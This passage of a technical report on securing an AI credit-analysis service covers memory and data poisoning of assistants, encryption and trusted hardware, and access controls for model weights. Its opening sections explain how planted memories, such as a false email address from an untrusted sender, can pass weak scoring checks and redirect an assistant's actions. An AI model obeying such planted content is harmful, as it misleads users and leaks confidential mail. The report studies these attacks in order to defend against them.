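An instruction (*t* = 1) in an email from a stranger (*o* = 0.2) scores 0.8 on the second test, so the assistant rejects it. A colleague's new email address from the same source counts as contact information (*t* = 0.1) and scores only 0.08. If the language model rates the address essential (*u* = 1), the note also passes the first test, even with a reliability of zero. By this arithmetic, the middle level could accept a false address that diverts confidential mail. The strictest level directly assesses whether a note could change the assistant's behaviour, and rejects it if the risk is high. Torres and colleagues report that their defences, which also screen memories on retrieval, greatly reduced successful attacks with little loss of usefulness.

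Approval can make an assistant less personalised, because it may no longer remember what a user told it. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured this effect on harmless conversations. A language model that checked each message before storage blocked 0.4% of them. Another check, applied when memories were retrieved, withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. A reviewer examined 50 of the withheld memories and found good reason to distrust only two.

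The retrieval check had no detectable effect on accuracy (the 95% interval ran from a 2.6-point loss to a 3.8-point gain) and increased token use by 3%. Most of the memories it withheld weren't needed for a correct answer. An earlier version of the study attributed a 4.4-point loss to the check, but 2.9 points of that loss arose because the protected and unprotected systems ran on different models.

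Some assistants unintentionally discard part of the poisoned content because they extract facts from a message instead of saving it whole. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), four memory systems stored over 95% of the planted content, while another, Mem0, stored less than half. Poisoning still made Mem0 worse at recalling genuine conversations.

### Testing an update and undoing it

Before releasing a new version, the company can run it on a fixed set of questions and block it if the score falls. This test catches clumsy poisoning but can miss a targeted attack. When Hillel and colleagues planted the invented animal, the model's score on a general knowledge test stayed at about 60%. The ten agents tested in *MemPoison* completed 91% to 97% of ordinary tasks correctly, yet planted memories corrupted 55% to 67% of their responses in the attack tests.

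The company's fixed test should include questions that an attacker would care about, such as the ratings of businesses close to default. The company can also give the old and new versions of the model the same recent accounts and look for groups of borrowers whose ratings have changed together. A fixed test delays legitimate changes. After a tax reform, a model that has correctly learned the new rules will fail questions that still have the old answers, and the company can't release it until someone revises the test.

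Rollback means switching a model back to weights the company saved from an earlier version. The switch takes little time, but it discards everything the newer version learned from honest data. If the poison arrived ten weeks before anyone noticed, the company has to go back at least that far, then retrain without the poisoned records.

A memory or document store allows more selective repairs. Karunanidhi recorded an identifier for every planted memory and could return the store to its exact earlier state. A real defender won't have a list of the false entries but can delete everything from one source or period if the system recorded where and when it got each item. Security specialists interviewed by IT Pro recommend keeping such records and setting expiry dates for memories from less trusted sources. When memories expire, users have to repeat what they have already told the assistant. Restoring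 the memory store can't undo a payment or an email, so one of the specialists also wants a person to approve irreversible actions.

### Controls that are too loose or too tight

Karunanidhi, whose company makes the memory system, found that it shipped with a setting too loose to have any effect. The system ranks memories by a score that includes

*a* × similarity to the question + *b* × trust in the source

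with trust set at 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted sources. A planted memory can therefore outrank a genuine one if its advantage in similarity is greater than 0.7 × *b* / *a*. With the shipped values, *a* = 0.60 and *b* = 0.15, the threshold was 0.175. The planted memories repeated the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32. Accuracy under attack was 31.7%, compared with 30.0% without the defence, a difference well within chance.

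Changing the values to *a* = 0.45 and *b* = 0.35 raised the threshold to 0.544 and accuracy to 47.5%. Karunanidhi then removed the poison and marked the genuine answers as coming from an untrusted source. Accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%, because the system no longer retrieved any of them. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many of the retrieved memories can come from untrusted sources, so that these memories neither displace the others nor are excluded entirely, but has not tested this.

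The credit-analysis company can run both tests on a copy of its system. First it plants some false but harmless records and counts how many affect the answers with the control on and off. If the two counts are about the same, the control is too loose. Then it sends in genuine new information through its least trusted source, such as a new client. If the system still can't use that information after the waiting period, the control is too tight.

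Everyday records can also show that controls are too tight. Clients may keep reporting an error they have already corrected, or reviewers may find that most rejected items were genuine. In federated learning, Malkani advises checking accuracy at each hospital. One attack on the heart disease data lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 points under median aggregation and by almost nothing under plain averaging, but the drop was not visible in the overall average accuracy.

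If a control never rejects anything, the company needs to test it with planted records before trusting it. One of the defences in Bhowmik's study was meant to block every message that didn't come from the user. It rejected none of the 2,250 messages because the test conversations didn't record who had sent each one, and the system assumed the user had sent them all.

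## Encrypting models and data in storage and in use

The controls on training data and updates protect what a model learns, but they don't stop anyone from copying the finished weights or reading the accounts that banks send in. The credit-analysis company can encrypt both with little loss of performance while they are stored on a disk or sent over a network. Protecting them while the model runs is harder, because an ordinary computer has to decrypt data before it can calculate with it.

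### Storage and transit

Most systems encrypt files with AES, a standard cipher that runs fast on modern processors because they have special circuits for it. Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a top speed of about 13.9 gigabytes per second on a single processor core in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. At that rate, one core could decrypt a language model with eight billion weights, a file of about 16 gigabytes, in just over a second. The server decrypts the model once, when it loads it, and this doesn't change the model's answers. Encrypting a bank's question on its way to the API takes a negligible share of the time needed to answer it.

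This encryption protects against someone who steals a disk, finds a forgotten backup or taps a network cable, but it does little against someone who can get the key. If the server fetches the key automatically when it starts, an intruder with an administrator's password can wait for the server to decrypt the weights and then copy them. The company also needs to keep a second copy of the key somewhere safe, because it cannot read its own file if the key is lost.

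Even if the key is well guarded, the weights and the banks' accounts are readable in the machine's memory while the model is running. On a rented server, the cloud provider controls the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, and anyone who controls the hypervisor can read that memory. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes data in use as the blind spot of conventional encryption.

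### Trusted execution environments

A TEE protects data while a computer is using it. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts everything the virtual machine writes to memory, with keys that the hypervisor never holds, and detects any tampering. Intel's older SGX protects a single program, so the company has to trust less software but do more work to set it up. With TDX, the company also has to encrypt the virtual machine's disk separately, as Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confidential LLM Inference*.

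Most of a language model's arithmetic runs on a GPU, a chip that does many calculations at once, so the protected area has to include the GPU. In Nvidia's confidential mode, the CPU and GPU encrypt the data and commands they exchange, but the H100 keeps data unencrypted in its own memory. The H100 also can't encrypt traffic between GPUs, so a company that spreads a model over several H100s has to send that traffic through the CPU, which is much slower. Newer Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200, can encrypt the traffic between them.

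Attestation lets the company check a machine before trusting it with the weights:

1. As the server starts, the processor records a hash of the software that it loads.
2. The processor and the GPU each sign a report of their state, using keys that trace back to the manufacturer. The GPU's report includes a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
3. A key service checks the signatures, makes sure that the manufacturer hasn't revoked the certificates, and compares the reports with a list of approved values.
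4. If everything matches, the key service releases the decryption key, and the server decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

In tests by Schambach and colleagues, attestation took about 1.2 seconds. The verifier ran on the same machine, so there was no network delay, and it skipped some checks that it could not yet perform on that hardware. A complete check would probably take longer, but the server needs it only at start-up.

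Attestation has a larger effect on adaptability. Every software update changes the hashes, so the key service rejects the new version until someone adds it to the approved list. Even an urgent fix to the serving software has to wait for that approval. If the company approves versions automatically to save time, an intruder who can submit an update may be able to get the key.

A TEE can also leave some administrators with access to the data inside it. Many cloud services use Kubernetes to manage software across many servers. Schambach and colleagues warn that a Kubernetes administrator can open a session inside a confidential virtual machine and read its data. Their system releases keys only to an approved application, not to the whole virtual machine, and disables the functions that copy a program's memory to a file. These additions caused no measurable slowdown beyond that of confidential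 mode itself.

### Three measurements of the slowdown

Published estimates of the slowdown differ by a factor of more than ten. Asad and Grunseid tested B200s. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) at Mozilla tested a single H100 in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich also used one H100. Throughput means the tokens the system produces per second across all users.

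| Study | Hardware and task | Loss of throughput | Delay before the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, inference with tuned software | 1–3% | varies |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, inference with stock software | 30–40% | varies |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% | does not apply |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, Mistral-7B | 15.0% | 21.8% longer |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% | 27.8% longer |
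| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, Llama 2 7B | 4–8% | not given |

The throughput losses given here for the Mozilla test differ from the 17.7% and 21.1% that Wang and colleagues report, because they divide by the throughput with encryption and this report divides by the throughput without it. Mistral produced 1,458.65 tokens per second without encryption and 1,239.26 with it. A company would therefore lose 219.39 tokens per second, or 15.0% of its capacity. The published 17.7% is the extra capacity it would have to buy to make up the loss.

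Each study also has limitations buyers should know about. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor with a commercial interest in showing that protection slows systems down very little. They also assumed that the hardware was secure without testing it. Intel supported the ETH Zurich study, which compares Intel's processors favourably with GPUs for some tasks. Wang and colleagues ran their test without Secure Boot, which allows only signed software to load when a machine starts, so they do not claim that their configuration was fully secure. Disabling it probably had little effect on speed once the machine was running.

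### Where the time goes

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the processor sends the GPU many short commands, such as an instruction to multiply two matrices. Asad and Grunseid found that protection increased the time to send a command from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds but hardly slowed the GPU's arithmetic.

They then built an artificial decoding step of 181 commands. They ran it once as separate commands and once as a CUDA graph, which records all the commands as a sequence that the processor can start with a single instruction.

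| How the processor sends the commands | Unprotected step | Protected step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 separate commands | 2,644 microseconds | 6,358 microseconds | 2.41 times |
| One bundle | 2,500 microseconds | 2,589 microseconds | 1.04 times |

The protected step took 3,714 microseconds longer. At 12 microseconds each, 181 commands would account for 2,172 microseconds of that, a little under 60%. Asad and Grunseid treat 12 microseconds as a minimum, and they measured about 31 microseconds per command on a machine with eight GPUs in confidential mode.

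Real serving software can't always bundle everything. The widely used program vLLM splits its bundle at every attention layer, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, and so sends about 185 commands per step. In a test with a model of nine billion weights, protection added 2.28 milliseconds to a step of 4.51. If *t* is the length of an unprotected step and *e* is the extra time, the share of throughput lost is

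*e* / (*t* + *e*)

which gives 2.28 / 6.79, or about 34%. If the step had taken 45 milliseconds, the same delay would have cost only 5%. Larger models and larger batches of requests make each step longer, so the fixed delay matters less.

This explains much of the disagreement between studies. The 4–8% loss that Chrapek and colleagues measured shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. Schambach and colleagues ran a small, fast model on an H200, which is closely related to the H100, and report overheads of 62.8% when the model handled one request at a time and 35.0% when it handled 64. Like Wang and colleagues, they appear to divide the difference in throughput by the protected figure, so the loss of throughput was about 39% and 26%.

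Stock software also loses time when it copies each new token back to the processor. Normally the GPU works on the next token during the copy, but in confidential mode it has to wait for the copy to finish. This reduced the throughput of Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, by 34% to 39%. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker thread, which cut the time per token on one GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without protection. Their best single-GPU result, a loss of under 1%, came from a model with 72 billion weights, whose longer steps would have made the fixed delays less important in any case.

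Other Blackwell measurements fall between the tuned and stock figures. On the B300, *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports losses of 13–22% for ordinary models and up to 25% for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. It attributes these losses to the link between the protected virtual machine and the GPU, which handles transfers one at a time. The credit-analysis company should therefore treat a 1–3% loss as a target for skilled engineers, and plan for a much larger one if it installs standard software unchanged.

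### How the workload changes the loss

When several GPUs share a model, they also have to encrypt the results they exchange. Most of this traffic occurs while the model processes the prompt, so the performance loss is greatest for short answers to long prompts. With a mixture-of-experts model on eight B200s and prompts of 1,024 tokens, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048. The credit-analysis company could therefore face a relatively large loss, because its customers send long accounts and may want only a short verdict.

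The loss also depends on how the company divides the model among GPUs. In tests with 256-token answers, splitting the attention calculation between two GPUs raised the loss from 9.0% to 14.5% as the prompt grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. With a different model, whose attention calculation stayed on one GPU for each request, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range. Using fewer GPUs can also reduce the loss. In the standard test, four B200s lost about 1.5%, against about 3% for eight, and still produced 94% as many tokens as the eight.

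GPUs constantly exchange data during training, and software changes can't remove the delay from encrypting it. With encryption, most of the training runs took 11% to 13% longer. One run took 24% longer because it used less precise numbers, which sped up the arithmetic and left the exchanges as a larger share of the total time.

Loading a model in confidential mode is slow too. According to *The Serialized Bridge*, a model with 120 billion weights took 287 seconds to load, although the hardware could move the same data in well under a minute. The delay hardly matters to a company that loads one model and leaves it running, but it would matter if the credit-analysis company fine-tuned a separate model for each bank and swapped them on one GPU. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested this kind of swapping with three models on an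 H100. Throughput was 45–70% higher without protection, which means protection reduced it by 31–41%. Once loaded, the models answered at the same rate with or without protection.

The longer delays before the first token in the Mozilla test probably come mostly from queueing. Wang and colleagues sent Mistral ten requests per second, and the average wait rose from 280 seconds without protection to 341 seconds with it. In a separate test, the same kind of machine completed at most 1.54 requests per second without protection. If the requests in the two tests were similar, the server was badly overloaded with or without protection, and the queue grew longer when protection slowed it down.

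The gap can be much larger when a system is near its limit. With 32 requests in progress, Qwen3-30B-A3B typically took 2.9 seconds to produce its first token without protection and 20.8 seconds with it, because only the protected system had reached its maximum throughput. With 40 or 50 requests in progress, both systems were close to their limits and the gap was 9.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% more capacity as a starting point, then testing with real traffic.

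A small service may not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models on CPUs under TDX and SGX, and generally lost less than 10% of throughput. For small batches, a confidential H100 GPU cost up to twice as much per token as a protected CPU. The CPU lost this advantage with batches of about 128 requests or with longer inputs. When a model was too large for one CPU's memory and ran on a machine with two, TDX lost 12% to 24%, and SGX was up to 230% slower.

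### Fewer tools for finding faults

Confidential mode removes some of the tools engineers use to find out why a system is slow. Precise timings can reveal what a program is calculating, so Nvidia disables detailed GPU profiling and some timers. The company's profiling program still runs but no longer records GPU activity, and one timing function can return a negative duration.

The missing timer can itself slow the system. At startup, some serving software times several versions of a calculation and keeps the fastest, so without a reliable timer it may choose a slow one. Asad and Grunseid solved this by switching to a different clock on the GPU. Engineers can still measure total throughput and examine the work done on the CPU.

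The company could investigate problems on an identical server with protection switched off, using invented accounts. But that server would not reproduce delays that occur only in confidential mode, such as the GPU waiting for a token to reach the processor. Switching off memory dumps, as Schambach and colleagues do, also makes crashes harder to diagnose.

### What the hardware does not stop

A TEE protects the model from the machine's operator, but anyone with a valid account can still query the model, and a competitor can use the answers for distillation. Encryption also does not limit what the answers reveal about individual training records, so that requires a separate method such as differential privacy.

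A TEE also does not filter out poisoned data. Attestation can show that the company's approved training program ran without interference, but not that the accounts it learned from were honest. If the finished model contains a backdoor, the TEE will protect its weights just as it would protect those of a clean model.

Since 2025, researchers have shown that someone with physical access to a server can fit a small device between the processor and its memory and observe or interfere with the encrypted data passing through. In some demonstrations they recovered secret keys, including those that sign attestation reports. With a signing key, an attacker could make an unprotected machine look like a genuine TEE and receive the model weights. Schambach and colleagues designed their system on the assumption that a TEE withstands an attacker who can probe memory, and these demonstrations weaken that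 assumption.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects more reliably against a remote intruder or a curious administrator than against someone who can open the server, so a company still has to consider who runs the data centre and who can enter it.

### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data without decrypting it. For example, a bank can encrypt a question, keep the key and send the encrypted question to a company's server. The server runs the model on it and returns an encrypted answer, which only the bank can read. The bank doesn't have to trust the server's hardware, because a device attached to the server's memory would reveal nothing about the question.

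The method protects the bank much better than it protects the company, which can no longer monitor the questions. In the language-model systems *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) and *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the server holds the weights unencrypted, so a cloud provider that could steal them before still can. Jayashankar and colleagues also exclude model extraction from the attacks they defend against, and note that encryption alone doesn't prove that the server calculated the answer correctly.

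These systems use a scheme called CKKS, which can add and multiply encrypted numbers and change their order. That is enough for the large matrix multiplications in a language model. But the model also needs exponentials, divisions and square roots, which the scheme can't calculate directly. Developers replace them with polynomials, which need only addition and multiplication. For example,

*e*^*x* ≈ 1 + *x* + *x*²/2

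At *x* = 0.5 the polynomial gives 1.625, close to the true value of 1.649. At *x* = 5 it gives 18.5, while the true value is 148.4. A polynomial approximation is accurate only within a limited range, and widening that range or reducing the error requires more terms.

More terms also mean more multiplications. An encrypted number can go through only a limited number of multiplications before the server has to refresh it, a slow operation called bootstrapping. Developers therefore look for ways to keep the values small. Softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into shares that add up to one, shows how. If softmax(*x*)ᵢ is the share for score *i*, then

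softmax(2*x*)ᵢ = softmax(*x*)ᵢ² / Σⱼ softmax(*x*)ⱼ²

The server can divide all the scores by four, use a short polynomial for the exponentials of these smaller numbers, and then apply the formula twice to recover the shares for the original scores. For example, scores of 0 and 8 become 0 and 2, whose shares are 11.9% and 88.1%. Applying the formula once changes the shares to 1.8% and 98.2%, and applying it again changes them to 0.03% and 99.97%. Each application still needs a polynomial in place of the division.

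Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, measured how the polynomials affect accuracy. They ran ordinary text through the model, recorded the range of values that reached each function, widened each range by a safety factor of 1.2 and fitted polynomials over the widened ranges. This raised perplexity by about 1%, from 12.67 to 12.79, which suggests only a small loss of accuracy.

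That result comes from running the polynomials without encryption on just 1,016 tokens of general text. The study does not report the encrypted model's perplexity, though three encrypted runs on one prompt all produced the expected next token. Fan and colleagues also warn that unusual inputs could fall outside the ranges. A company whose borrowers include a few very unusual businesses should therefore fit and test the polynomials on its own records. Perplexity may not reveal a problem, since in experiments by Ramesh and colleagues, private training improved perplexity but led to more false claims.

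### How long an encrypted answer takes

Speed is a much bigger problem than accuracy. Jayashankar and colleagues estimate that Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, needs 112 terabytes of memory in the form that encrypted calculation requires. Their software compresses this by a factor of more than 100 and processes a prompt in 43 seconds on several GPUs. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) reported that automating the division of work between GPUs gave faster times. All the times below are for Llama-3-8B.

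| Study | Hardware | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | One H100 | Read a 128-token prompt | 366 seconds |
| You and colleagues | One H100 | Read a 128-token prompt | 94.5 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Eight H100s | Read a 128-token prompt | 25.3 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | Read a 128-token prompt | 21.6 seconds |
| Yu and colleagues | One A100 | Write one token | under 100 seconds |

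The time to generate each token is an estimate, calculated by adding up the times for separate parts of the model. At 100 seconds per token, a 200-token answer would take more than five and a half hours. The unprotected Qwen3-8B in Asad and Grunseid's tests took 5.48 milliseconds per token while serving 64 requests at once, so the same answer would take about a second. The tests used different GPUs, but that explains very little of the difference. A 128-token prompt is also far too short to contain a full set of accounts.

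The time needed to process a prompt on one H100 fell by almost three quarters between Fan and colleagues' study in September 2026 and You and colleagues' in November. Even after another improvement of that size, the credit-analysis company's service would still be too slow for any lender to use for conversation.

### Multi-party computation

Multi-party computation divides the data between several computers so that none of them can read it alone. To hide a turnover of 500, for example, a bank could send 812 to one server and −312 to another. Real systems choose the shares so that each one looks like a random number. The servers can add two hidden numbers by adding their own shares separately. Multiplication is harder. If the numbers are *a*₁ + *a*₂ and *b*₁ + *b*₂, their product is

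*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₁*b*₂ + *a*₂*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂

Each server can calculate one of these four terms from its own shares, but the two middle terms mix shares from both servers, so the servers have to exchange masked data to calculate them. Exponentials and divisions need either many such exchanges or approximations like those in homomorphic encryption. If the two servers' owners secretly pool their shares, they can read everything.

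The method can also hide the weights from the customer, but the exchanges make it slow. *FuseFSS* (2026) describes a two-server system and models a delay of 0.5 milliseconds per exchange on a local network and 4 milliseconds over a longer distance. If a token needed 1,000 exchanges in sequence, the servers would wait half a second for messages on the local network or four seconds over the longer distance. The system also needs new cryptographic keys for every inference.

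*From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security methods for AI services, reports that PUMA was the first system to run a model with seven billion weights this way, taking about five minutes per token. That result is older, but the review finds that cryptographic methods are still orders of magnitude slower than ordinary inference and that most tests use much smaller models.

Newer designs divide the work differently. In *Maverick* (2026), the customer's computer hands the matrix multiplications to a server and uses masks prepared in advance to hide its data. The principle is that a customer who wants to multiply a matrix *W* by private numbers *x* can add random numbers *r* first, because

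*W*(*x* + *r*) − *Wr* = *Wx*

The server receives only *x* + *r*, and the customer subtracts *Wr*, which it already has. Maverick generated tokens 10 to 12 times faster than a rival private system in a data centre, but the number of exchanges still limits its speed.

For now, the credit-analysis company could use homomorphic encryption only with a much smaller model. BERT-Base, a 2018 language model with about 110 million weights, can sort short texts into categories but can't write explanations. You et al. ran it on encrypted input in 15 seconds on one H100 and in 8.1 seconds on eight consumer GPUs. The company could train such a model to classify a borrower's risk from a short summary of the accounts. A bank that takes days to approve a loan could wait 15 seconds. It would never have to show the company its borrower's figures.

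## Controlling who can reach the model and its data

Encryption keeps out people without the key, but some people need the key to do their work. Engineers at the credit-analysis company install new versions of the model, analysts correct the archive, and banks send questions. The company has to decide what each of them may do, and now also what AI agents may do.

### Permissions and approval for staff

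Least privilege means giving each person only the access that their work requires. An engineer who maintains the company's website needs neither the borrowers' accounts nor the weights. The rule adds almost no work or delay while people's jobs stay the same. But an analyst who joins a new project has to wait for someone to grant access, and someone has to remember to withdraw the old permissions.

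Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity besides the password. If that proof is a texted code, staff can be tricked into typing it into a fake login page. A hardware security key protects better against this because its reply works only for the genuine site. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND recommends such keys for anyone who can reach a model's weights. The keys add a few seconds to each login, and the company needs a safe way to replace lost ones.

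The company can also run testing, training and the live service on separate machines with separate accounts. An intruder who takes over a test machine then finds only invented borrower records. However, some faults appear only with real data, so engineers take longer to find them.

For the most sensitive actions, the company can require a second person's approval. In the system Anthropic described in May 2025, an employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical key and gives a reason, and a second person has to approve the request at that moment. The permission then expires automatically. An attacker who has taken over one employee's account therefore can't reach the weights without deceiving or compromising someone else.

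Approval takes little time if the company reserves it for rare actions. If twelve engineers each need the weights once a month and wait 20 minutes for approval, they lose a total of four hours a month. If analysts had to wait as long for each of 40 daily look-ups in the archive, they would lose more than 13 hours a day. Frequent requests also encourage people to approve without reading. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of taking over an engineer's account. The attacker's chance of reaching the weights is 0.2% if the approver accepts one bad request in ten, but 1.8% if the approver accepts nine in ten.

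Two-person approval is also difficult in emergencies. If the service fails at night, the company needs a second person on call, or it will be tempted to create a way round the rule. RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass two-person approval of security-relevant code. At its higher security levels, it adds a wait of at least 24 hours before changes to the software that handles the weights take effect. Otherwise an attacker who controls two employees' computers could propose and approve a change overnight.

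### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and grouped its recommendations into five levels, each of which includes everything in the levels below it. A security layer counts as independent if the experts believe it would still work after every other layer had failed.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers |
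|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multi-factor login, least privilege, access logs | not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Hardware keys, weights kept only on servers, outside testing | not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Two-person approval, restricted ways of using the weights | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, TEEs | 4 |
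| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret material | 8 |

RAND gave no prices, but its staffing figures indicate the scale. SL3 calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger, and SL4 for about 100 people. RAND expected SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than lower levels. It judged SL5 impossible in 2024 and thought that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. But RAND also listed several priority measures that AI companies could adopt within a year and mostly had not, including keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them.

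The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would harm productivity and collaboration. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable. For SL3, RAND itself would allow 100 people to run their own programs on the weights with limited output, 50 to work with them freely on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies.

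The credit-analysis company has little reason to prepare for a state's top-priority operation. It could adopt SL2 and add two-person approval from SL3, since a dishonest employee is a realistic threat. RAND advises organisations at the lower levels to use standard security products, because building their own is more likely to introduce weaknesses than remove them.

### Where the laboratories stand

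In December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below it. Reuters could not verify the account, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, but Anthropic's own statements are consistent with it. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards covered criminal groups, corporate spies and basic insiders but explicitly excluded state attackers and sophisticated insiders. In August 2026 the company acknowledged the same gaps and maintained that no leading developer had reached the necessary level, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

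RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes a standard of 262 controls for SL3 and estimates that an organisation could introduce them in six to twelve months. Going beyond SL3 would reduce adaptability more. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the *Financial Times* that they would have to isolate their systems and restrict employees' access. According to coverage of her remarks, this could slow development.

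A company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of Anthropic's risk policy by the research institute GovAI, reports that Anthropic now thinks some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other companies match them. This is a stronger argument for common rules than against the controls, because a delay that applied to every laboratory would not change their relative positions.

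SL5 has become more feasible for a narrow purpose. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for data centres that run finished models, which builders could construct today with proven technology. The design limits connections, keeps software fixed and restricts physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security and emergency response, not general use. For laboratories that also train models, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* with security staff from several AI companies. They want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Since secure buildings and chips take years to develop, a laboratory would have to start on them well before deciding.

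### Limits on outgoing data

Large models have one advantage for the defender: their weights take a long time to copy. If *W* is the size of the file and *r* is the fastest rate at which data can leave the building, a thief who uses the network needs at least

*T* = *W* / *r*

A company can therefore cap *r* and use the extra time to detect the theft. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind in 2025 but has not published the rates. It expects eventually to set the limits low enough that even a thief who had broken into much of the system would have great difficulty finishing before someone noticed.

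The cap must be high enough for legitimate answers to get through. A token is about four bytes of text, so a service that sends a million tokens per second needs roughly 4 megabytes per second (MB/s). The credit-analysis company might send 1,000 tokens per second, or 4 kilobytes per second (KB/s). The table compares a one-terabyte weight file, which is realistic for a leading laboratory, with the 16-gigabyte file of an eight-billion-weight model.

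| Outgoing limit | One-terabyte model | 16-gigabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MB/s | 2.8 hours | 2.7 minutes |
| 10 MB/s | 28 hours | 27 minutes |
| 4 MB/s | 2.9 days | 67 minutes |
| 4 KB/s | 7.9 years | 46 days |

The laboratory can't set its cap below 4 MB/s without delaying its customers, so it gains at most about three days. The company can go down to 4 KB/s and gains 46 days, even though its model is much smaller, because the protection depends on the model's size relative to normal traffic. Both figures are optimistic, since a real cap needs spare capacity for busy periods and a thief may not need the whole file. RAND notes that a copy with only four bits per weight can still work well. If the original uses 16 bits, such a copy would take 17 hours to leave the laboratory and 12 days to leave the company.

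For SL4, RAND suggests limiting the data that leaves a protected site each year to about 5% of the size of the weights, though it wants more research on the threshold. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or 1.6 KB/s, enough for about 400 tokens per second. A site serving a million tokens per second would need 2,500 times as much. This helps to explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about the limit. Some called it extremely useful and easy to live with, while others called it ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate work. Thiergart and colleagues avoid the conflict because their secure network has no public service. They assume that the network's outputs are much smaller than the model, and accept that the method fails if they aren't.

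A 10 MB/s limit on outgoing data hampers research more than customer service, because researchers move much larger files. During training, developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from which they can restart after a fault. Sending a one-terabyte checkpoint to another site every three hours requires 93 MB/s, well above the limit. A researcher studying how a model works may also want to save its internal calculations. At 20 kilobytes per token, those for a billion tokens fill 20 terabytes, which would take 23 days to export at 10 MB/s.

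The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires anything too large for the cap to travel on encrypted disks. They concede that this may make it impossible to train one model across several sites, and their only alternative, which is speculative, is to have couriers carry updates between sites once a day. Researchers can avoid some transfers by running the analysis where the weights are stored and exporting only the results, or by removing the model's reasoning before its answers are exported.

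RAND also proposes individual quotas, under which a researcher could run any program on the weights but take out only one gigabyte a month. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to steal a one-terabyte model. If RAND's suggested maximum of 50 account holders conspired, they would need 20 months, or five months for a four-bit copy of a 16-bit model. However, RAND notes that much of the popular software for debugging and studying models' inner workings requires full access to the weights. Researchers would have to rewrite those tools or use them in an isolated room.

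### Keeping research teams apart

An employee can explain an idea in conversation, which a cap on outgoing data doesn't prevent, so laboratories also use compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge among teams so that few people have all of it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's five levels to such ideas. At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it. The third level introduces formal compartments with their own lists of members, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these to constrain daily work noticeably.

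The fourth level forbids AI coding assistants that run outside the organisation's machines, restricts foreign travel and requires someone to review what employees publish. The fifth bars anyone from belonging to more than one of the most sensitive compartments and may include living quarters on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recognise that separating people this way is particularly hard in AI research, where progress often comes from combining ideas from different areas.

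These predictions about lost speed come from a workshop with 20 participants, ten of whom took part remotely in their own time, and from interviews with eight experts. No measurement supports them. Only one workshop participant is listed as having expertise in AI research, so AI researchers, who would bear most of the burden, had little say in estimating it. Still, experts who favoured strong security did not generally deny the burden, but disagreed with the others about whether the benefit was worth it.

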